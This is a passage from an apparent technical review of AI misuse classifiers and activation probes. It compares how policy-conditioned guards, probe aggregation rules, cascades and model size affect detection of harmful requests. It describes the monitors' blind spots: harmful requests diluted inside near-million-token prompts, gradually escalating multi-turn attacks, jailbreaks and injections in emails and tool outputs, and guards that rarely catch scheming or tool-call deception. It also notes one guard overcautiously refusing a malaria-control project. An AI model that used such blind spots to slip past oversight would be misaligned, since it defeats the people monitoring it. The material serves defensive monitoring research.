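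DynaGuard does use the policy to some extent. When the researchers deleted every rule, it and the two versions of Qwen labelled nearly everything safe. Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how well it adapts to removed rules, because its F1 with the full policy was only 0.27, and a model that seldom flags violations will often be right once the policy allows them. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version had the best average score among the models compared, on benchmarks that included rules absent from its training data. A guard can evidently get better at enforcing new prohibitions and still be poor at allowing content after the rule against it is removed.

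### Augmented Policy Training

To make the policy matter during training, Liu and colleagues developed a method called Augmented Policy Training, which changes the policy from one example to the next. It makes two kinds of change:

- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the prompt is unsafe, at least one category that it violates must remain.
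- Guideline editing starts with a prompt that is safe under the current policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the most relevant category, or adds a new one, so that the prompt becomes a violation. If the prompt is plainly harmless, the policy and label stay the same.

Suppose a user asks which shares to buy, and the original policy does not forbid it. Guideline editing could add a category that forbids investment advice and change the label to unsafe. The training data would then contain the same question with two different labels, and the guard could label both correctly only by using the policy.

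The researchers applied the method to two small models, using a training set of 48,192 original and altered examples. They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data.

| Model | Familiar policy, F1 | Financial policy, precision | Financial policy, recall | Financial policy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 0.72 | 38% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
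| Llama 3.2 1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 90% | 78% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0.82 | 93% | 72% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 97% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 80% | 81% | 0.80 |

After Augmented Policy Training, the one-billion-parameter Llama model matched Granite Guardian 8B on the financial policy and did much better than Llama Guard 3 8B. Gemma scored 0.80, no better than the original model's 0.81, so the method only recovered what ordinary fine-tuning had lost. On a third benchmark, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar categories, Gemma's recall was 74% originally, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% after Augmented Policy Training. The method did improve both models' ability to name the financial rule that a prompt had broken. F1 on that task rose from 0.19 to 0.39 for Llama and to 0.34 for Gemma, while ordinary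 fine-tuning reduced it to 0.02 or less.

More training data alone does not explain the Llama gains. When Liu and colleagues duplicated the original examples to reach the same total, F1 on the financial policy was 0.67, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Category deletion alone gave 0.77. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67 because it only turns safe examples into unsafe ones, so the resulting guard flagged everything.

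Neither change turns an unsafe example into a safe one, so the guard sees prompts that become forbidden when a rule is added but none that become acceptable when a rule is removed. DynaGuard handled the second case badly. Liu and colleagues explain that a harmful prompt may violate several categories at once, so making it acceptable would take many careful edits that a language model might get wrong. A company that relaxes its rules, as Anthropic did for biology questions, would need examples of prompts that become acceptable. The researchers tested only English prompts and did not study deliberate attempts to get past the guard.

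*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents. It trains guards on policies of 1 to 100 rules, with examples in which changing the policy or the agent's behaviour changes whether the agent complied. It also reorders and relabels the rules so that a guard can't rely on a rule's position or number.

### Models that reason over a written policy

Some developers instead train a model to reason about whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which must infer the boundary between allowed and forbidden content from many labelled examples. A developer can revise the policy without retraining the model and read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict.

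In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the models received several policies at once and scored a point only if they applied all of them correctly to a text. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. The smaller one was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.1%. Specialised training therefore made the models better at applying policies in this test, unlike in the results of Liu and colleagues.

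The absolute scores are low partly because the marking is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The report does not say whether the test policies also appeared in training, so the improvement may not show that the models can apply unfamiliar policies. *RePolicy* (2026) handles multiple policies differently, by training a guard to select the relevant ones from a larger set before giving its verdict.

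Evidence from other researchers is less encouraging. Feng and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models with no specialised safety training a written constitution and asked them to score how well each conversation complied with it. Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 13.6% of the seven excluded kinds of failure, less than half as many as the fine-tuned guard, though it did better on hidden tool use (14.7% against 2.8%). The other five models caught nothing, because they occasionally gave safe conversations such bad scores that no unsafe conversation crossed the threshold needed to keep the false positive rate to 1%. A policy-based classifier that looks reasonable at its default setting may be useless at the false positive rate a product requires.

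In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the company LatchBio tested guard models on 33 biology tasks with concealed dangers, such as disguised pathogen genomes, and 40 routine research tasks. Given a written biosecurity policy, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8 of the dangerous tasks (24%) and 11 of the routine ones (28%), which is worse than chance. Shieldstral, a policy-based classifier from the French company Mistral, also did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41.

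With 33 dangerous tasks, a recall of 24% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%, so the test is too small to rank the guards precisely. The reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard explicitly cited the policy in 72% to 82% of trials, which suggests that the difficulty lies in applying the policy. In one case, the model took a concealed threat for ordinary gene editing to improve a crop. It applied the right rule but lacked the biological knowledge, or did not do the analysis, needed to recognise a violation. In another case, it refused a malaria-control project because the policy exempted defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon. That is arguably a fair reading, so a clearer policy might have prevented the error.

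OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. The model's reasoning also makes it slow and expensive to run on all content, so the company uses smaller classifiers to select what a similar internal model will assess.

When a developer knows the policy in advance and can generate examples, training a guard on them seems worthwhile. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) executed tool calls to help determine whether each one broke a policy, then trained guards on them. Compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, adding a trained guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate requests. The test scenarios were new but came from the same ten families of policies as the training data, so the result doesn't show how well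 such a guard would enforce an unfamiliar policy.

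## What happens when inputs are longer or arrive over several turns?

A classifier can miss a request it would normally catch because other text surrounds it. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, which averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt, missed 14% of short requests for help with cyber attacks, but 99% when such requests were inside very long prompts. Long conversations cause related problems, and the fixes for long prompts don't solve them.

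### What the Gemini probes trained on

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on several kinds of input that were missing from the training data, the validation data or both.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short benign security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Benign security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
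| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

The researchers made the long prompts by combining a request with enough public code repositories to approach Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

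The researchers left long prompts out of training because the activations take up so much memory. Gemini's dimensions are not public, but Llama-3.3-70B represents each token as 8,192 numbers at each layer. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take up about 15 gigabytes. A full training set of such prompts would not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the data would have to move in and out continually. Training one probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

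### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe gives each token j a score s_j, then has to combine the n scores into one.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s_j |
| Attention | Σ a_j·s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q·x_j) |
| Maximum | the largest s_j |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (1/w) Σ s_j over any w consecutive tokens |

In the attention rule, x_j is the token's activations and q is a second list of learned weights, so the probe learns how much each token should count as well as how harmful it looks. Most of the Gemini probes also pass the activations through a small neural network first, then add together the results from several sets of weights, called heads.

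Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +8, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if its mean token score is above 0. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is (50 × 8 − 150) / 200 = 1.25, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is (400 − 899,950) / 900,000, or almost exactly −1, the mean for a prompt with nothing harmful in it. The mean falls below the threshold once the prompt is longer than 450 tokens.

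Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of any other token. In the 200-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99.7% of the total weight, and the combined score is almost 8. In the 900,000-token prompt, they get 5% of the weight and the score is about −0.5, so the probe misses the attack. The probe would need a weight ratio of about 2,250 to catch it, but a ratio of 1,000 already gives a nearly perfect score on short prompts, so training on short prompts does little to push the ratio higher.

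*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the values that determine the weights (here q·x_j) stay within fixed limits, the weight on every item shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows.

The maximum rule avoids dilution, because adding tokens can never lower the largest score. But each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one benign token in a million gets a spuriously high score, and tokens are independent, the probability of at least one such score among 900,000 is

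1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

The same probe would wrongly flag only 0.02% of 200-token prompts. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure for long prompts could be quite different. If tokens were independent, keeping false alarms on long prompts to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 90 million per token. The validation data contained 8,283 ordinary short prompts. If they averaged 500 tokens, that would be about 4 million tokens, far too few to measure so low a rate.

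A rolling mean smooths out isolated spikes. With a window of ten tokens, one spurious +8 among scores of −1 gives a mean of −0.1, which is below the threshold, while ten consecutive harmful tokens scoring +8 each still give a mean of +8. However, the rule could miss a request whose harmful tokens are so scattered that no window contains more than one.

### Results on long prompts

The probes' errors on long prompts mostly follow this pattern. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments computes an attention-weighted mean within each ten-token window, then takes the maximum over all windows.

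| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
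| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The two probes trained with attention on short prompts show the trade-off. Replacing attention with the maximum at test time reduced missed attacks from 88% to zero but raised false alarms from zero to 44%. The 20-head maximum probe had a false alarm rate of 82% on long prompts but only 1.1% on ordinary short ones. We would expect that increase if each long prompt gave the probe as many chances to make a mistake as about 150 independent short prompts. A maximum probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of long prompts.

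The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, which shows that attention can work at this length. The selected probe did almost as well, missing 3.0%, without the extra training compute. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven and the attention probe missed three, so the difference could easily be chance.

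This test may overstate how well the selected probe works on long inputs. The researchers designed it after finding that existing probes failed on long prompts, so it wasn't a blind test. Each attack was also an intact request surrounded by code, which is easy to detect with a rule that looks for a short run of high scores. An attack that depended on details spread throughout a long document might be harder to detect.

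Switching to a maximum can also expose errors that dilution would otherwise hide. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) trained small networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16, then tested them on sets of 4,096. With the maximum in place of attention, the networks were right 36% of the time. Their scores contained small biases that had not mattered in training, but the top items in large sets were so close in priority that these biases changed the ranking.

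### The best rule depends on the input

On shorter inputs, the results are almost reversed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a lot could go wrong, such as requests for medical advice. All their inputs were 4,000 tokens or shorter. Probes that used attention or the mean did better than those that used the maximum or rolling means, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Even so, their attention probe showed signs of dilution, giving a lower score when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before a question about how to harass people.

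For exchanges of about 3,000 tokens, averaging the scores of several windows may work better than taking the highest score. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that rules that take the maximum, or something close to it, let a few alarming words outweigh a benign context, a problem related to the probes' reliance on wording. They compared averaging the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows with other rules on chemical weapons requests, using a version of AUC that emphasises low false positive rates.

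| Rule, on Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Rolling means with attention, as in the Gemini study | 70.1% |
| Sliding windows, weighted towards the highest | 78.9% |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 81.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven scores on benign text | 81.7% |

The second rule comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which averages over windows so that one spurious token can't flag a whole exchange. The 2.1-point improvement, from 78.9% to 81.0%, is smaller than the 2.8-point standard deviation of the new method's results, though He and colleagues also found gains on two other language models. Their formula allows the eight windows to overlap, so all of them could come from a single 23-token passage rather than from different parts of the exchange.

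### Conversations over several turns

A conversation can begin with harmless questions and gradually become malicious. Kramár and colleagues generated attacks of this kind, along with security conversations that develop similarly but stay benign. The training data included only 41 of these attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged |
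|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones. Training on long prompts didn't solve the problem, so multi-turn attacks must be difficult for some reason besides length. One likely cause is that the probe had so few examples to learn from. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 61 benign conversations, so each false alarm changes the rate by 1.6 points and small differences in the last column mean little.

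The moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations. It behaves much like a maximum because its average gives half the weight to the current token, so a single score of +8 after a run of −1 scores still produces an average of 3.5.

A probe could instead track how the conversation changes. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which studies attempts to extract private information from AI agents, found that probes designed for single prompts don't carry over directly to conversations. It proposes measuring how far the activations drift from one turn to the next, and reports that this detects multi-turn attacks with few false alarms. But drift alone can't identify misuse, because innocent conversations change subject too. He et al. found that their method still raised false alarms on long technical discussions between a benign expert and a model.

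There is little evidence about how well probes handle multi-turn misuse from new sources. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improved probes by adding an instruction to classify the input, and tested them only on benchmarks absent from training. But all its test inputs were single-turn, and it describes any extension to conversations or tool calls as a conjecture.

No classifier in the Gemini study did best on every kind of input, and adaptive attacks remained a largely unsolved problem. The ranking also depends on how the errors are weighted. With the weights Kramár and colleagues usually used, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.0% and the selected probe had 2.6%. When they made missed attacks count one-fifth as much and reset the probe's threshold, the probe had the lower error, at 0.9% compared with 1.3% for Flash. But at that threshold, the probe missed 10% of long attacks and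 39% of multi-turn ones.

### Choosing among 100 random seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though for half the designs the gain was 0.3 points or less. The best design's error was nearly 4 points lower than the linear mean probe's, so the choice of design mattered much more than the choice of seed.

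The attention probe seed that did best in validation was not the best on the test data. It had a test error of 3.5%, close to the median seed's 3.8%, while another seed had an error of only 1.8%, lower than that of any classifier in the main comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That seed presumably coped much better with long prompts, but the validation data contained none and so could not reveal the advantage. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

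The researchers also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probes, and an early one independently reproduced the maximum rule. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts, but the scores that guided the search included some long prompts, so these results are weaker evidence of generalisation than the selected probe's. When the researchers simulated repeating the seed selection, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time, so neither is clearly better.

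### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade sends a request to the language model only if the probe's score is between two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, and then uses the language model's verdict. It treats requests that score below t₀ as benign and flags those that score above t₁.

To choose the thresholds, a developer can sort the requests by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. Letting the probe label the k lowest-scoring requests as benign changes the total error by

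L(k) = Σ (probe's error − language model's error)

where the sum is over those k requests. A similar sum gives the effect of letting the probe flag the highest-scoring ones. The developer can then take requests from whichever end adds less error per language-model call saved. Sometimes the total error falls, because the probe is right about a request that the language model gets wrong.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built with Gemini 2.5 Flash could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The figure mentioned earlier, 8% of requests sent to Flash, is for the setting with the lowest error, although an appendix to their paper puts it at about 3%. Sending a random 8% would have left the error at about 2.6%, so the benefit comes from sending the requests that the probe is most likely to get wrong. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at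 every cost.

Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the cascade may not be better than Flash alone. For the probes, the intervals reflect how much the result would vary with a different set of 100 seeds. For the language models, they reflect the limited size of the test set. Neither kind accounts for the possibility that future attacks will differ from those in the test. The researchers also chose the cascade's best setting using the test data, which makes its error look slightly lower than it should.

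Other studies support using probes as a first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system that adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build the cascade into a single probe, which starts with a simple calculation and computes more complex terms only if the case is still unclear.

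McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of conversations their probe was least certain about to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and this worked as well as running the model on all of them. They counted a conversation as uncertain if its score was close to the median. This suits their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. When misuse is rare, however, the median request is an ordinary benign one, so a deployed cascade would need different thresholds.

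A cascade helps only if the probe's mistakes have intermediate scores. In the worked example, the mean probe gives an attack in a 900,000-token prompt a score of almost exactly −1, the same as harmless text. The cascade would classify the prompt as clearly benign without passing it to the language model, however good that model is at reading long prompts.

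## Do larger or more flexible classifiers generalise better to new misuse?

The answer depends on which part of the classifier is larger. In the best-controlled comparison, guards built on larger pretrained language models caught more unfamiliar failures than guards built on smaller models from the same family. Putting a more flexible classifier on top of the same language model has brought no consistent improvement. "Bigger" can mean at least four things, and many comparisons change several of them at once:

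- A larger head, which is the part that turns a language model's activations into a score. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while a two-layer network that Fomin tried on the same activations has about 2.1 million.
- A larger pretrained model beneath the head, such as Llama-3.3-70B in place of Llama-3.1-8B.
- More fine-tuning, meaning more training steps or more weights that are free to change.
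- More labelled data.

### The U-shaped error curve

Statisticians traditionally expected the error on new data to follow a U-shaped curve as a model's capacity grows. For a model that predicts a number, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from using a family of models too simple to fit the true pattern. Variance measures how much the trained model's predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is variation that no model could predict. A very small model has high bias, so adding capacity lowers its error at first. Past some point, the extra capacity mostly fits random patterns in the training sample, and variance rises faster than bias falls.

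The U-shaped curve implies that a model with zero training error has almost certainly overfitted, so it can't explain why large neural networks often generalise well.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. In one experiment, they classified handwritten digits using 10,000 training images and N randomly generated features, with one weight per feature for each digit. When many sets of weights fitted the training data equally well, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. As N grew, three things happened:

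1. While N was well below 10,000, the test error followed the familiar U shape.
2. At N = 10,000, the model had just enough weights to fit every training label exactly. Test error peaked here, and the classifier was no better than guessing.
3. Beyond 10,000, the training error stayed at zero while the test error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

The peak occurs because only one set of weights fits the data when a model is just large enough to fit it. Suppose a model has one feature, and its single training example has a feature value of 0.1 and a target output of 1. The weight has to be 10, so a new input with the value 0.3 gets an output of 3. Now add a second feature that equals 1 in both inputs. Many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 0.99. The model then outputs 1.02 for the new input, so a small change in the input no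 longer has a large effect.

Belkin and colleagues expect a classifier with a single output to need at least as many parameters as training examples to reach the threshold. Fomin's benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, so his linear probe has far fewer parameters than this and his two-layer network has far more.

Later work found the same pattern in modern networks and identified conditions that weaken it. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) credits Nakkiran and colleagues with demonstrating double descent in deep networks and showing that more data can sometimes make a network worse. The threshold depends on the number of examples, so adding examples can move a model of fixed size from beyond the peak back towards it. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a second descent can also appear as training continues, and illustrates double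 descent with image classifiers trained on data with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that double descent is most prominent when labels are noisy, and less pronounced when developers stop training early. Wrong labels matter because a model has to distort its predictions to fit them. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back three decades and notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, so parameter count is a poor guide to the complexity of the learned function.

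Belkin and colleagues assume that each new example comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so a developer can't use either curve to predict how a larger classifier will handle a new kind of attack.

### Memorising the exceptions

Extra parameters can make a classifier rely more on a shortcut even as its average error falls. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs where most blond people were women, so gender was a shortcut that failed for blond men. They weighted the examples so that each group, defined by hair colour and gender, counted equally, then measured the error on the group that did worst. This error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data, although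 the larger networks had lower average error.

In a second experiment, which more closely resembles a probe, Sagawa and colleagues changed only the size of a classifier trained on features from a fixed, pretrained image network. The classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a classifier with 90 random features. Classifiers large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

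A hypothetical example shows why. A developer has 1,000 training prompts, and whether a prompt opens with "How to" predicts the correct label for all but 50. The activations also contain a real but noisy sign of harm, which is right for 85% of both the 50 exceptions and the other 950 prompts. The developer weights the exceptions so that together they count as much as the other 950.

| Cue | Error on typical prompts | Error on exceptions | Weighted error | Prompts to memorise for zero training error |
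|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to" opening | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Sign of harm | 15% | 15% | 15% | 150 |

A small model can't memorise individual prompts, so it gets the lowest weighted error by using the sign of harm. A large model can reach zero training error with either cue by memorising the prompts that the cue gets wrong. Memorising each prompt takes additional weight, and training tends to find solutions with small weights, so the large model uses the opening, which leaves 50 prompts to memorise instead of 150. Memorising those prompts doesn't help it classify new ones, so it misclassifies nearly all new prompts for which the opening is misleading.

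Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression with many extra noise features. If n is the number of training examples and m the number of exceptions, then under their conditions

squared weights using the shortcut ≤ a + b·m

squared weights using the real cue ≥ c·n

where a, b and c are constants. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. They also showed that in this setting, once a model can fit all the training data, reweighting the examples no longer changes the classifier that training converges to. The tendency towards small weights that explains the second descent on familiar data can therefore make the exceptions worse.

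Large models don't always do worse on exceptions. In simulations, larger models had the lowest worst-group error once the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made exceptions as common as typical examples. Discarding data also helped. When Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the hair-colour examples, chosen so that the groups were equal in size, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, lower than that of the small network trained on all the examples. The two networks had about the same average error.

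The harm from extra parameters also depends on the training method. Without reweighting, small and large models both did badly on the worst group. In the example above, a small model trained without reweighting would rely on the opening, because doing so gives 5% error instead of 15%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, under ordinary training, relying on a spurious cue can improve performance on familiar data. If the training data contain no exceptions, as in the earlier toy dataset, a large model has none to memorise, so this mechanism gives no reason to prefer a small one.

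### Larger heads on the same activations

Fomin ran the most direct test of head size for misuse, training a linear probe and a two-layer network on the same Llama-3.1-8B activations. With one dataset left out at a time, the linear probe had a pooled AUC of 0.912 and the network had 0.841. The two were much closer in accuracy, so the linear probe's advantage is less clear than it looks from AUC alone.

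| Result with one dataset left out | Linear probe | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.912 | 0.841 |
| Accuracy, weighted by dataset size | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| Recall on LLMail | 71.4% | 45.8% |
| Recall on AdvBench | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Recall on HarmBench | 42.8% | 44.8% |

The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, the probe on four, and they tied on two. LLMail, the set of injections in emails, accounts for the network's lower average. Without it, the network would average 83.7% and the probe 82.9%. Pooling may also exaggerate the difference in AUC if the network's scores vary more in scale from one training run to the next.

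Both classifiers used the same training data and activations, but they differed in more than head size. Fomin penalised large weights in the linear probe but used dropout for the network, randomly switching off parts of it during training. He also reports only one network size and one set of training settings, and a better-tuned network might do better. The result is therefore weak evidence that flexibility itself harms generalisation. Still, neither this result nor the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues gives reason to expect a larger head to help. In that experiment, logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the same edited questions.

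A linear classifier can also be made larger by giving it more input features. Fomin's sparse autoencoder turns Llama's 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, but a linear probe on these features had a pooled AUC of 0.838, lower than a probe on the original activations. On Gemma-3-27B the sparse features did better, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3% for the original activations. A simpler method, which compares each prompt's distance from the average attack and the average benign prompt, had 76.0% accuracy on Llama, nearly 6 points below the linear probe.

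### Larger pretrained models

In Fomin's results, the larger language models had a smaller gap between cross-validation and LODO, but the difference may come from model family rather than size. The gap was about half as large for the 8B and 27B models, which are Llama and Gemma, as for the 2B and 4B models, which are both Qwen. Within Qwen, doubling the size raised the LODO AUC by less than 2 points.

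Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B brought no overall gain, and the larger model's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) AUC was 0.910. Fomin used only 299 LLMail prompts for the 70B model, but accuracy without that dataset was about 83% for both models. Results on individual datasets changed much more. With a classifier on each model's last layer, recall rose from 79% to 95% on the password game but fell from 99% to 65% on InjecAgent, which contains injections in tool outputs.

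Feng and colleagues provide a better test, because they trained guards of three sizes in each of two families on the same data with the same settings. Every threshold again allowed a 1% false positive rate. The last column of the table gives all six guards' results from the experiment with more varied training data. The averages cover only the seven excluded kinds.

| Guard's base model | Recall, familiar unsafe | Recall, jailbreaks | Average recall, excluded kinds | Average recall after adding the other six kinds |
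|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 46.3% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 12.4% | 21.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 26.5% | 24.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 41.9% |

With the original training data, average recall on unfamiliar failures and recall on jailbreaks both rose with model size in the Gemma and Qwen families. But recall on familiar failures rose too, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar failures narrowed only from 65 points to 60 for Gemma and from 62 to 60 for Qwen. Model family also mattered, since the 9B Gemma guard caught more jailbreaks than the 32B Qwen guard.

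Larger guards were no better at catching some failures. Every guard caught 0% of insecure code and less than 1% of tool-call deception. Recall on scheming was 36% for the smallest Qwen guard, 19% for the middle one and 25% for the largest.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of pretraining, because Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each guard by training small matrices added to the model, and these contain more weights in a larger model. They also suspect that the shared settings may have suited the 27B Gemma model badly. If so, its small gain over the 9B model understates the benefit of size. Still, the comparisons are good evidence that a larger base model helps a fine-tuned guard on average. In the refusal tests described earlier, three model families had guards of two sizes, and in all three, inserted refusals changed the larger guard's verdict less often.

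### More data and more fine-tuning

Training on more varied data raised the average detection rate more than using a larger model did. The 2B Gemma guard caught 36.7% of unfamiliar failures when trained on the other six kinds, compared with 32.9% for the 27B guard trained on the original data. The 1.5B Qwen guard caught 32.9% with the additional training, compared with 28.5% for the 32B guard without it. As before, some of this improvement comes from similarities between the kinds of failure.

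Size helped more than added training data for jailbreaks, the only one of the seven kinds that involves misuse by a user. Adding the other six kinds to the training data raised the 2B Gemma guard's recall on jailbreaks to 44%, still below the 49.5% of the 27B guard trained on the original data. The smallest Qwen guard reached 24%, compared with 32% for the largest. A developer therefore can't assume that adding labelled data of other kinds will make up for a smaller model.

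There is less evidence about the amount of fine-tuning. Neither Fomin nor Feng and colleagues varied how long they trained a guard while holding everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced Gemma 2 2B's recall on an unfamiliar financial policy, but they compared fine-tuning with none, so it is unclear whether longer fine-tuning would reduce recall further. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger limits on the weights of large models lowered error on the worst-performing group but raised average error. This suggests that fine-tuning for the highest average score may reduce performance on the groups the model handles worst.

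### Released guards of different sizes

Comparisons between released guards are much harder to interpret. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guards, ranging from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models are not safer. They describe an inverse correlation between size and detection, but the correlation they report between recall and the logarithm of size is slightly positive (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). With only 14 guards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

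The guards' false positive rates also differed, ranging from 21% to 63%, and a guard can raise its recall just by flagging more of everything. Subtracting each guard's false positive rate from its recall roughly corrects for this, and raises the correlation with size to about 0.56. However, this result depends on the three smallest guards, which use an older type of language model. Among the other 11, the correlation is about −0.2, because the two largest guards barely distinguished unsafe texts from safe ones.

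The guards also differ in their training data and in what their developers counted as unsafe. These differences can matter more than size. For example, Liu and colleagues' one-billion-parameter guard, trained on varied policies, matched an eight-billion-parameter guard on the financial policy. The test texts came from established public datasets, so even a clear correlation would be weak evidence about new misuse. The study is a reason not to choose a released guard by its size, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that a larger base model helps when the training data and false positive rate are the same.

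### Why the base model and the head may have different effects

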